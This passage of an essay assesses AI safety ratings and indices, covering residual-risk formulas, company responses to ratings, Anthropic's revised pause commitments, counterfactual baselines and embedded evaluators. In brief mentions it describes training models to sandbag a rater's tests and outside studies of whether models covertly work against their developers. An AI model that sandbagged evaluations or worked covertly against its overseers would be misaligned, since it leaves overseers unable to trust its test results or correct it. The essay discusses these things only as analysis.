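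The formula also penalises useful deployment. A model that helps a million doctors has more exposure than one that nobody uses, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may score worse than GPT-2 simply because it can help to design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. This is a serious objection to using residual risk as an overall verdict on a company, but it is less serious if residual risk is weighed against the benefits. A rater could also set a limit for each danger and mark a company down only for exceeding it. A company could then grow without losing marks, provided its safeguards kept each risk below the limit. But someone would have to choose the limit, and companies would have a motive to report whatever kept them under it.

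Small developers of open models are the hardest case, because they look harmless until their models spread. Suppose a developer releases a model with a hazard of 5, an exposure of 1 and safeguards that prevent 60% of the harm. Its residual risk is 2, lower than Q's. A year later, people have copied the model so widely that its exposure is 20, and many have removed the safeguards, which now prevent only 20% of the harm. The residual risk is now 80, eight times P's. The developer may not know this, since it can't see what people do with their copies.

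A rater could partly deal with this by scoring an open model at release as if its safeguards were already gone, and by using a forecast of its eventual use instead of the number of users on the first day. In the example, that would give 5 × 20, or 100. The forecast would often be far too high, because most open models never become popular. A small developer could reasonably complain about a bad score for harm that may never happen. It would be fairer to publish a range and revise it as download figures come in, though those figures would miss copies that people share directly.

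## Do ratings change what companies do?

The best defence of practice-based indices is that they are meant to improve conduct and should be judged by whether they do. Restaurant hygiene ratings are worth having if they make kitchens cleaner, even though they don't measure whether the town needs another restaurant. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's index could be well worth publishing even if a top grade gives no information about a company's net effect on risk.

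This defence works only if ratings cause companies to improve in ways that matter. Companies do seem to respond to ratings, but mostly when responding is easy.

### How companies responded to earlier ratings

Chatterji and Toffel, two of the researchers who tested whether KLD's environmental ratings predicted pollution, also studied how companies reacted to such ratings in *How firms respond to being rated* (2010). They expected the strongest response from companies with poor ratings, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. Companies with poor initial ratings did improve more than others. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and companies with cheap improvements available.

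Ratings may even affect unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley found that unrated manufacturers changed their behaviour on toxic emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. A manager who expects a rating soon has a reason to cut emissions first. If AI companies behave similarly, a safety index could influence developers it doesn't cover, and it would work better alongside regulation than as a substitute for it.

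A good rating can also lead a company to do less of what the rating rewards. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos describe an example in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). In the early 1990s, KLD began rating companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. One of its founders hoped this would encourage other companies to give more. Those companies didn't respond, and the companies rated generous cut their giving from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

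Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers didn't want shareholders to think they were giving too much to charity. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise companies with favourable ratings, though more slowly. Safety differs from charity because a company that tests its models may avoid lawsuits, which shareholders should like. But a long pause would cost a frontier developer a great deal of revenue, and a reputation for being willing to pause might worry its investors.

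### Transparency scores rose, then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the longest series of scores for AI companies, but its method changed between editions.

| Edition | Average out of 100 | Companies | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Same 100 indicators, but companies submitted reports |
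| December 2025 | 40 | 13 | New and stricter indicators, and fewer companies submitted reports |

The 2023 average comes from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and the later two from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). (The project's website gives 41 for 2025.)

The rise in scores in 2024 is fairly good evidence that an index can get companies to disclose more, because the indicators hadn't changed and the researchers had asked companies to report on each one. But some of the gain may have come from information that was already public in 2023 and that the researchers had missed. The gains also varied widely between companies, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

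Roughly half of the later fall in the average score came from adding new companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scored four companies for the first time, and they got 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been just under 50. This comparison is rough, because five companies from the 2024 edition had left the index. The stricter indicators must explain some of the rest of the fall.

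But some companies did disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late. Meta's score fell by 29 points. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from near the bottom to the top two. This fits the idea that low scores push companies to improve and high scores don't, though with six companies it could easily be chance.

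Companies can also stop cooperating. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was one of two companies that prepared a report in 2024 but left the researchers to compile one in 2025.

### What has changed since the Future of Life Institute began grading

Max Tegmark, whose institute publishes the index, makes the strongest claim for its influence. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. That may be true, but he has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check what companies discuss internally. For each change, the table separates the cause somebody has credited from other possible explanations.

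| Change | What somebody credits | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta answered the institute's 2026 survey | Tegmark cites participation as a sign that companies care about the index | Few, since the survey is part of the index |
| Google became more open about its whistleblowing policy by December 2025 | Tegmark mentions it as an improvement during the years of grading | California's new AI safety law, SB 53, which protects whistleblowers |
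| Anthropic published broader channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy in March 2026 | Anthropic says the update matches its rewritten policy | SB 53 |
| Meta published a fuller safety framework | The institute links new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines | Pressure from the index or from customers |

The only clear effect of ratings is on whether companies answer the survey, and that effect is small. According to Kulp, Meta was the only American company that didn't answer in December 2025. Meta answered in 2026, but xAI stopped, so participation didn't grow.

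Whistleblowing is a better example, since employees may be the first to notice a danger. Anthropic (2026) says its update also lets employees ask informally whether something might violate the policy. Google's improvement was more limited, because it still hadn't published its full whistleblowing policy when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the 2026 edition. Having a policy may not be enough to protect employees, either. The institute found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company.

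Meta's fuller framework raised its Safety Frameworks grade from a D+ to a C- and helped raise its overall grade from a D to a D+. The new laws seem a more likely reason for the fuller framework than the earlier grades. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and a company can be fined for ignoring a law but gets only bad publicity for ignoring the index. The index could still have affected what Meta put in the framework, or made legislators more eager to require one.

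If poor grades worked as poor environmental ratings did, the lowest-graded companies should have improved most. Seven companies appeared in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions, and six of them scored higher in the second. The top three gained 0.15 points on average and the bottom four gained 0.01, but the difference is due to a sharp fall in xAI's score. The other three low scorers gained about 0.21 on average, slightly more than the top three. The institute also changed some indicators and reviewers during the year, so both comparisons are weak evidence.

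Some companies did not make easy improvements after being graded. Z.ai had received three grades before the July 2026 edition and DeepSeek two, yet neither had published a safety framework, perhaps because they respond to Chinese regulators rather than to ratings.

Mistral could provide a better test, because the institute first graded it in July 2026. If Mistral publishes a framework soon and similar European developers without grades do not, the index will deserve some credit. This comparison would help separate the effect of the grade from that of European law.

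### Anthropic's promise before and after

The main evidence against the defence is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pause commitments while the institute was grading them. Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow because it publishes every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

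| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | To carry out its own plans whatever rivals do, but not to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry alone |
| When it will delay | When it can't bring the risk down to an acceptable level | When it has a clear lead, or when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and it must catch up |
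| Future safeguards | Requirements tied to each danger threshold | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Key material on tests and safeguards | Regular reports on overall risk, with outside review in some cases |

The old promise had exceptions. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that reduced the risk enough, and the policy made some allowance for competitors' actions. In the new version, the promise to delay depends mainly on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its models are safe, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation that most worries critics of the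 AI race.

Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's own pace had about doubled in a year, which is close to that level. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research, and with the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect, rather than with the pace a year earlier.

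### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that they are safe. But passing those tests doesn't show that the models are dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.
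- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act. It found that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth instead.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights from the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have written easier requirements for its most dangerous future models, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

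These reasons rest on an argument about net effect. Anthropic writes in the new policy that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put it more bluntly, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

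If this is right, Anthropic could weaken its practices and still lower total risk, and an index that penalised the change would discourage it from doing so. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes hasn't arisen yet. Its rivals can also make the same argument about Anthropic, and if every company accepts it, no company will stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

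The index didn't prevent the change, but there is no sign that it contributed to it, since Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention safety ratings. The company might have weakened the policy sooner or further without outside graders, but there is no way to know.

### What the weaker promises cost

Judging by the grades, ratings change what companies do very little. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose despite the lost promise, and its overall score barely moved. Google DeepMind's Safety Frameworks grade fell from a C+ to a C, and its overall score dropped by 0.07. OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03, and Meta's rose by 0.22.

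The four companies that weakened their pause commitments gained an average of 0.03 points, while the other four companies in both editions lost an average of more than a third of a point. Reviewers didn't necessarily reward the weaker commitments. The leaders also published more detailed frameworks, the others had their own problems, and some of the weakening may date from before December. But any penalty was small enough for other changes to hide it.

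A much harsher penalty would also have made little difference, because the overall score is an average. Lowering Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade by a full letter would have reduced its overall score by about 0.17 points, and it would still have had a C+ and ranked first. A company choosing between that reduction and months of lost revenue would readily accept the lower score.

The written findings put more pressure on Anthropic than the grade did. The institute made the retreat one of its main findings, advised Anthropic to reverse it, and got the story into the press. In April, before the institute published its findings, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in cases its promises don't cover, and attributed the clarification to questions from readers. In the July version, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which is weaker than a promise. The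 clarification suggests that criticism can change a policy's wording, but Anthropic said that the substance hadn't changed significantly.

### Could a high rank do harm?

A high rank could increase risk if it reassured people who would otherwise have pressed for more safety. An employee might stop objecting to a rushed release because outside experts had rated her company the safest. Investors might ask fewer questions about catastrophic risk, and legislators might decide that the industry was regulating itself well enough.

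The evidence on legislators gives some reason to doubt this. Anthropic and GovAI both note that voluntary safety frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union, so good voluntary practice seems to have made regulation easier there. Congress has done much less, but Anthropic attributes this to an emphasis on competition and growth rather than complacency. This evidence is about frameworks, though, and a ranking could have a different effect.

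Investors could react to a top score positively or negatively. Lewis and Carlos found that investors punished companies for looking too virtuous. But a fund that wants to own responsible companies might treat first place as a reason to buy Anthropic's shares, much as ESG funds relied on scores that rewarded disclosure.

The effect of ratings on employees is harder to study, because it would mostly consist of objections that employees never raised. A top rank could strengthen the belief among Anthropic's staff that the world is safer if their company stays ahead. But they probably already have better evidence about the company's practices than a letter grade.

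A company citing its rank in a job advertisement, a pitch to investors or testimony to legislators would be direct evidence of reassurance. Anthropic didn't cite its rank when it announced its weaker policy, although it had come first in every edition so far and doing so could have helped its case. Without such examples, reassurance is a plausible harm rather than an established one. The risk also depends on what people hear about the index. A legislator who hears that Anthropic came first might relax, but would have little reason to after learning that its grade was a C+.

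## What would a rating of net effect have to measure?

Rating a company's net effect on risk would require estimating every way the world would be different without that company. The differences include the company's own systems, how fast frontier AI advances, how rushed and how careful rivals are, which safety methods they use, and what laws and industry norms require.

The table gives the best available measure of each, and the mistake a rater would be most likely to make.

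| What the rating needs | Best available measure | Who holds the data | Can outsiders check it? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated counterfactual | A written account of where staff, money and customers would have gone | Staff, investors and customers each know a part | The reasoning, but not the result | Choosing a flattering comparison |
| Contribution to the pace of the frontier | The company's lead in capability, including unreleased models | The company; public benchmarks for released models | Partly | Confusing a company's own speed-up with its effect on the frontier |
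| Effect on rivals' speed and care | Rivals' release schedules and testing times before and after the company's launches | Rivals | Hardly at all | Treating coincidence as cause |
| Residual risk of its own systems | Outside tests with and without safeguards, and records of internal use | The company and its evaluators | Partly, with access | Missing rare catastrophes |
| Uptake of its safety work | Methods that rivals use, and the risk these remove | Rivals | Only where rivals publish | Giving credit for what others would soon have found |
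| Effect on law and norms | Drafts of bills, lobbying records and successive safety frameworks | Legislatures and companies | Mostly | Giving credit for a law that would have passed anyway |

A company could open all its files and still not provide enough evidence to rate its net effect, because its rivals hold the records of how they responded to it. Changes in benchmark results and legislation are easier to examine, but they don't show who caused them.

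### What an estimate of acceleration would need

To estimate how much a company accelerates AI development, a rater has to compare when developers reach a given level of capability with when they would have reached it if the company had not been in the market. The rater also has to judge how much the lost time matters, since losing six months matters little if nobody would have used them to prepare.

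**risk added by acceleration = months lost × risk that each extra month would have removed**

The company's lead gives a first estimate of how much it speeds up AI development. If company A reaches some level four months before anyone else, the estimate is that removing A would delay that level by four months. The actual delay would be longer if rivals have been copying A or hurrying because of it, and shorter if A's researchers would otherwise have worked for those rivals. Either correction could be larger than the lead itself.

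The most thorough study of pace so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't supply the second date. Even that simpler comparison took a team equal to about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that, since October 2025, the company's models had been gaining points on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

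*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. A rater would have to settle this before asking how much of the industry's progress Anthropic had caused.

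Asking staff is easier but much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). For example, if half of the work is something other than coding, and the code is useless without it, even instant coding can at most double output (comment on a post by Thomas Kwa).

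Public documents can also mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. An index that relied on the public version would have repeated the understatement.

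Well-informed people had expected less acceleration, too. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If experts can be that far off about the actual world, their estimates of a world without Anthropic need wide margins of error.

### What an estimate of research value would need

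Safety research lowers risk only if developers use it, so estimating its value requires knowing which developers use a method and how much less dangerous it makes their systems. The estimate should exclude what others would have found anyway. If another group would have published the same method a year later, the company deserves credit for only one year of its use. The estimate should also subtract any harm the method does by making models more profitable or developers more willing to take risks.

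Citations measure little of this. A much-cited paper may never affect a product, and a rival may adopt a method from a blog post without saying so.

Influence on norms raises the same difficulty. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 the first of its kind and noted that more than 16 companies had since committed to safety plans. Governments deserve some of the credit for those plans, and Anthropic's influence may have been partly bad. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company may have abandoned an early promise to define its next safety level before reaching the current one. Anthropic replied that it had since changed how the levels work. Any rivals that followed Anthropic in making safety promises may also have learned from its revisions that they can rewrite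 them.

A company's influence on laws is easier to trace. Anthropic backed bills in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the exemption of smaller companies in the California and New York bills as a way to limit collateral damage, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether the exemption spares them. A rater could follow each clause through the drafts and find out who asked for it, but would still have to judge whether the bill would have passed without Anthropic's support.

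### Three baselines

If a frontier developer vanished, its staff, money and customers would go somewhere, and the answer can reverse the sign of its net effect. In the earlier model, total risk with company A is 0.75*r*, where *r* is the chance of catastrophe in the faster race before allowing for A's own care. Suppose *r* is 14%, so that the total with A is 10.5%. The table compares this with three different worlds. (The 13% is invented, like the model's other numbers.)

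| Baseline | What happens without A | Risk without A | A's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A never existed | The race starts later and runs more slowly | 10% | +0.5 points |
| A stops today | Rivals hire most of its staff and take over its customers, and the race slows only a little | 13% | −2.5 points |
| A behaves like the average rival | The race is just as fast, but A takes no special care | 14% | −3.5 points |

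On these numbers, founding A was a mistake, but closing it now would be a worse one. Closing A would lower the total risk only if it brought *r* below 10.5%, because without A's care the total risk is *r*.

The baseline in which A never existed suits a historian, or an investor deciding whether to fund another company with the same plan. Someone deciding whether to join A should ask what changes if one more person stays away, which is a narrower version of the question about closing A. The comparison with an average rival suits a board choosing between policies, since the company can't choose never to have existed.

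It is hard to tell from revenue figures where a company's customers would go if it closed. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. So Anthropic seems to have enlarged the market rather than just taken customers from OpenAI. But OpenAI might have grown faster without Anthropic, since many of Anthropic's customers would presumably have bought the next best model. If so, closing Anthropic would mostly move the money that pays for the race to other companies.

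A company looks best when compared with its average rival, because if every company is racing, racing counts as average behaviour and doesn't lower its rating. The rating also depends on which other companies are included. Adding a careless developer lowers the average and raises everyone else's rating, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. An electric car's avoided emissions likewise look largest when it is compared with a petrol car.

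All three baselines can also miss risk that companies add jointly. Suppose the risk is 10% with neither A nor B, and 13% with either or both, because one ambitious company is enough to set off the race. Removing only one of them changes nothing, because the other would still set it off. Each company therefore has a net effect of zero, although together they have added three percentage points. Each could truthfully say that the other would have raced anyway. A rater can deal with this only by also estimating the companies' combined effect, and then somebody has to decide how to divide the blame.

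### A specimen rating

An honest entry for company A might look like this, with *r* between 12% and 14%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A never existed, and its staff and investors' money went elsewhere |
| Net effect on risk | Between 1 point less and half a point more |
| Direction | Unknown |
| Assumptions | The risk without A is 10%; A is first half the time; A's care halves the risk |
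| Evidence that would narrow the range | Rivals' records of why they moved releases or shortened tests |
| Rank | None |

The range runs from 0.75 × 12% − 10%, which is one point less risk, to 0.75 × 14% − 10%, which is half a point more. The midpoint is a quarter of a point less risk, but publishing it would suggest that company A slightly lowers risk when nobody knows whether it does. A rank would not mean much either. If company B's range ran from half a point less to one point more, most of it would overlap with A's, and ranking A above B would suggest a finding that nobody had made.

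The range is also too narrow because only *r* varies. If A's chance of being first could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, the net effect would run from 2.5 points less risk to 2.25 points more.

In this model, whether A raises or lowers risk depends only on the ratio between *r* and the risk without A, and the break-even ratio is about 1.33. Two people who put the risk without A at 1% and 10% can therefore agree on whether A makes things worse, as long as they agree on how much A's presence multiplies the risk. A rater wouldn't have to settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, the question experts disagree about most.

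### What outside access could supply

Most of the missing evidence is inside companies, so the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access looked promising. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these embedded evaluators can observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This access is a good source of evidence on residual risk and on how fast the company is moving.

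Anthropic has so far gone further. In October it gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

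METR's 11-week study of acceleration was separate from this arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR's access let it make the later judgement better than any outsider could have from public documents, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of the key evidence about acceleration from the public.

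OpenAI's programme is more limited. It announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
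- **Transluce** will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

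thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They also won't show whether a Claude launch ever led OpenAI to shorten its tests. That evidence would be in messages and release decisions, and the assessors can't read the messages. The closest thing is a follow-on study, which OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027, of how test results inform release decisions. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not well placed to compare their pace because its agreement with OpenAI covers a single training run.

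The evaluators' independence is also a worry. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of the companies' models (METR, *Featured Research*). Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). But a bank can't decline its examiner or limit the visit to one department. A regulator with examiners in several banks can also compare their findings, which matters more for rating net effect than deep access to one company.

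Audits under Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, would depend less on a company's goodwill. They could substantially improve the evidence on residual risk if auditors check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. But an auditor who examines one company at a time would still learn little about that company's effect on the others.

Amodei's proposal for a stronger law would help more with measuring pace. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers, including automated research that could speed up the other three. If every frontier developer had to undergo that test, raters could compare companies on acceleration for the first time. METR has separately proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

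A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that evaluators can't obtain, and some of those might show why it released a model when it did. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and about 80 other alleged losses of control. California alleges that the company put "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

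### Choosing a format

A single number would be the easiest way to present all this evidence for readers, but also the most misleading. For the same company and the same facts, a rater could publish +0.5, −2.5 or −3.5, depending on the baseline, and readers would remember only the number. Combining that number with a grade for the company's practices would be even worse, because good paperwork could then offset a dangerous effect on rivals in the combined score.

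An index could grade a company's practices and its net effect separately. A company could then get a B for its precautions and a D for its effect on the AI race, which would show readers that the two can differ. But a letter grade puts a company at one point on a scale, so it can't represent an estimate that ranges from lowering risk to raising it. If raters added "unclear" to the scale, most frontier developers would probably get it. Raters' judgment on one grade could also influence the other, as in the halo effect found in ESG ratings.

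The remaining format is a practice grade with a plain statement of what it omits. For example:

*This grade describes the company's precautions. It does not show whether the company makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely, because that also depends on how other companies respond to it.*

This statement is true, requires no new data and takes almost no effort to add, but people skip statements like it. MSCI always maintained that its ESG ratings measured risks to companies, and ordinary investors still misunderstood them. The statement should appear directly beside the letter grade, not in a methods section, and be short enough for a journalist to copy.

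The practice grade with a plain statement is the best of the three formats for an index that relies on public evidence. An organisation that gains confidential access to several developers at once could publish a range for each developer's net effect, with its baseline, separately from the practice grade. This would not change what the practice grade means.

### The case for not rating net effect

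Raters have good reason not to attempt even a range. Whether A raises or lowers risk depends mostly on what its rivals would have done without it, and a rater knows little more about that than a well-informed reader does. Two careful raters with different views of the race would publish opposite results from the same evidence, and printing those results in a table would make the raters' views look like measurements.

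A range that crosses zero is also of little use to the company, but the company can act on the advice that comes with a practice grade whatever its net effect is. Evaluators have limited time, and estimating what would happen in a world they can't observe leaves them less of it for testing real safeguards. A favourable rating could also do harm if a company used it to excuse weaker precautions.

But people judge a company's net effect whether or not anyone publishes a rating. Researchers do it when they choose an employer, and Anthropic did it when it replaced its promise to pause, arguing that what matters is the risk from the whole industry. If no independent rater discusses net effect, people will have little to go on except the companies' own accounts, and each company has an incentive to choose a baseline that makes it look good.

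A rater could instead publish the evidence without a verdict. The rater would report each developer's lead over the next, its measured speed-up, the safeguards that rivals have adopted from it and the releases that rivals demonstrably hurried because of it, and would note the gaps in the data on each. Readers could then judge for themselves what would have happened without the developer, and two people who disagreed about Anthropic could at least find out whether they disagreed about that or about the evidence.

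## Could a rating penalise acceleration without making matters worse?

Safety indices barely count acceleration, but deducting points for it would not necessarily make companies slow down. A company could also recover the points by changing what the rater sees, which is usually easier. The simplest penalty, a deduction for leading the frontier, would probably do more harm than good. Some other designs could help, but most of them need someone inside the companies to check the facts.

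### How a penalty could backfire

If a rater deducted points from whichever company has the most capable public model, a company could avoid the deduction by training just as fast and releasing later. Rivals might feel less pressure for a while, which would be a benefit. But outsiders couldn't test the unreleased model, and the company could use it to build the next one.

The company could also release the model but make it look weaker than it is, by withholding its best benchmark results or training the model to do badly on the rater's tests (sandbagging). Or it could stop answering the rater's questions. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index already ignored its survey, and a penalty based on what companies disclose would give the others a reason to do the same.

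A penalty could also raise risk if a company responds to it honestly, by slowing down. In the earlier model of the race, total risk is 9% if *r*, the risk before allowing for company A's care, is 12%. Suppose a penalty persuades A to slow down, and A then comes first a quarter of the time instead of half. Total risk becomes 0.875*r*, so the slowdown reduces total risk only if it also brings *r* below about 10.3%. That depends on whether A's rivals relax or hurry to overtake it. The penalty might mostly slow down careful companies, because those that value a reputation for safety are the most likely to respond to it.

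A penalty for leading also rewards companies that follow closely. If a rating deducts 0.1 points per month of lead, a company three months ahead loses 0.3 points. The rival pushing it to go faster loses nothing. If the rival catches up, neither company loses any points, even though the race is then at its closest.

### Why targets distort behaviour

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. Release dates are now a rough guide to how fast a company develops AI, because a company usually wants to sell a finished model. A penalty based on those dates would give it a reason to delay releases, making them a worse guide to its pace of development.

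Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding one task can do harm even if the employer measures that task accurately. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't:

**pay = fixed wage + α × measured output**

The worker finds both tasks equally tiring and will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. If α is zero, the worker doesn't mind how that work is divided and will do some of each task. If α is slightly above zero, an hour on the measured task pays more than an hour on the other, so the worker neglects the other completely. An employer who needs both tasks done should therefore pay a fixed wage. If the tasks are less interchangeable, the worker shifts only some effort to the measured task, but more as α rises. Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is a teacher who neglects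 creative thinking because pay depends on test scores.

A rating might measure whether a frontier developer holds back public releases but not how carefully it handles its internal models. Today's grades are a weak incentive, which limits both the good and the harm they can do. Any penalty strong enough to change the pace of development would also give developers a reason to evade it.

### Surgeons and the sickest patients

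In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass patients, first by hospital and later by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of illness that weren't in the data, so they could improve their figures by turning away people who were sicker than they looked on paper. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

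Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They followed both bypass patients and about 1.8 million people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have almost no influence over who has a heart attack.

| Patients | Change relative to other states |
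|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | About 4% to 5% less ill beforehand, judging by earlier hospital use; deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point |
| Had a heart attack, with no hospital stay in the year before | More bypass operations; slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure |
| Had a heart attack, with a hospital stay in the year before | Readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, against an average rate of 9.4% |

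Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths to the choice of healthier patients, whereas some earlier studies looked only at the operations and concluded that the report cards saved lives. Dranove's team concludes that the report cards made patients worse off on balance, at least in the first few years. In the longer run, weak surgeons might leave the field and others might improve. One clear benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better.

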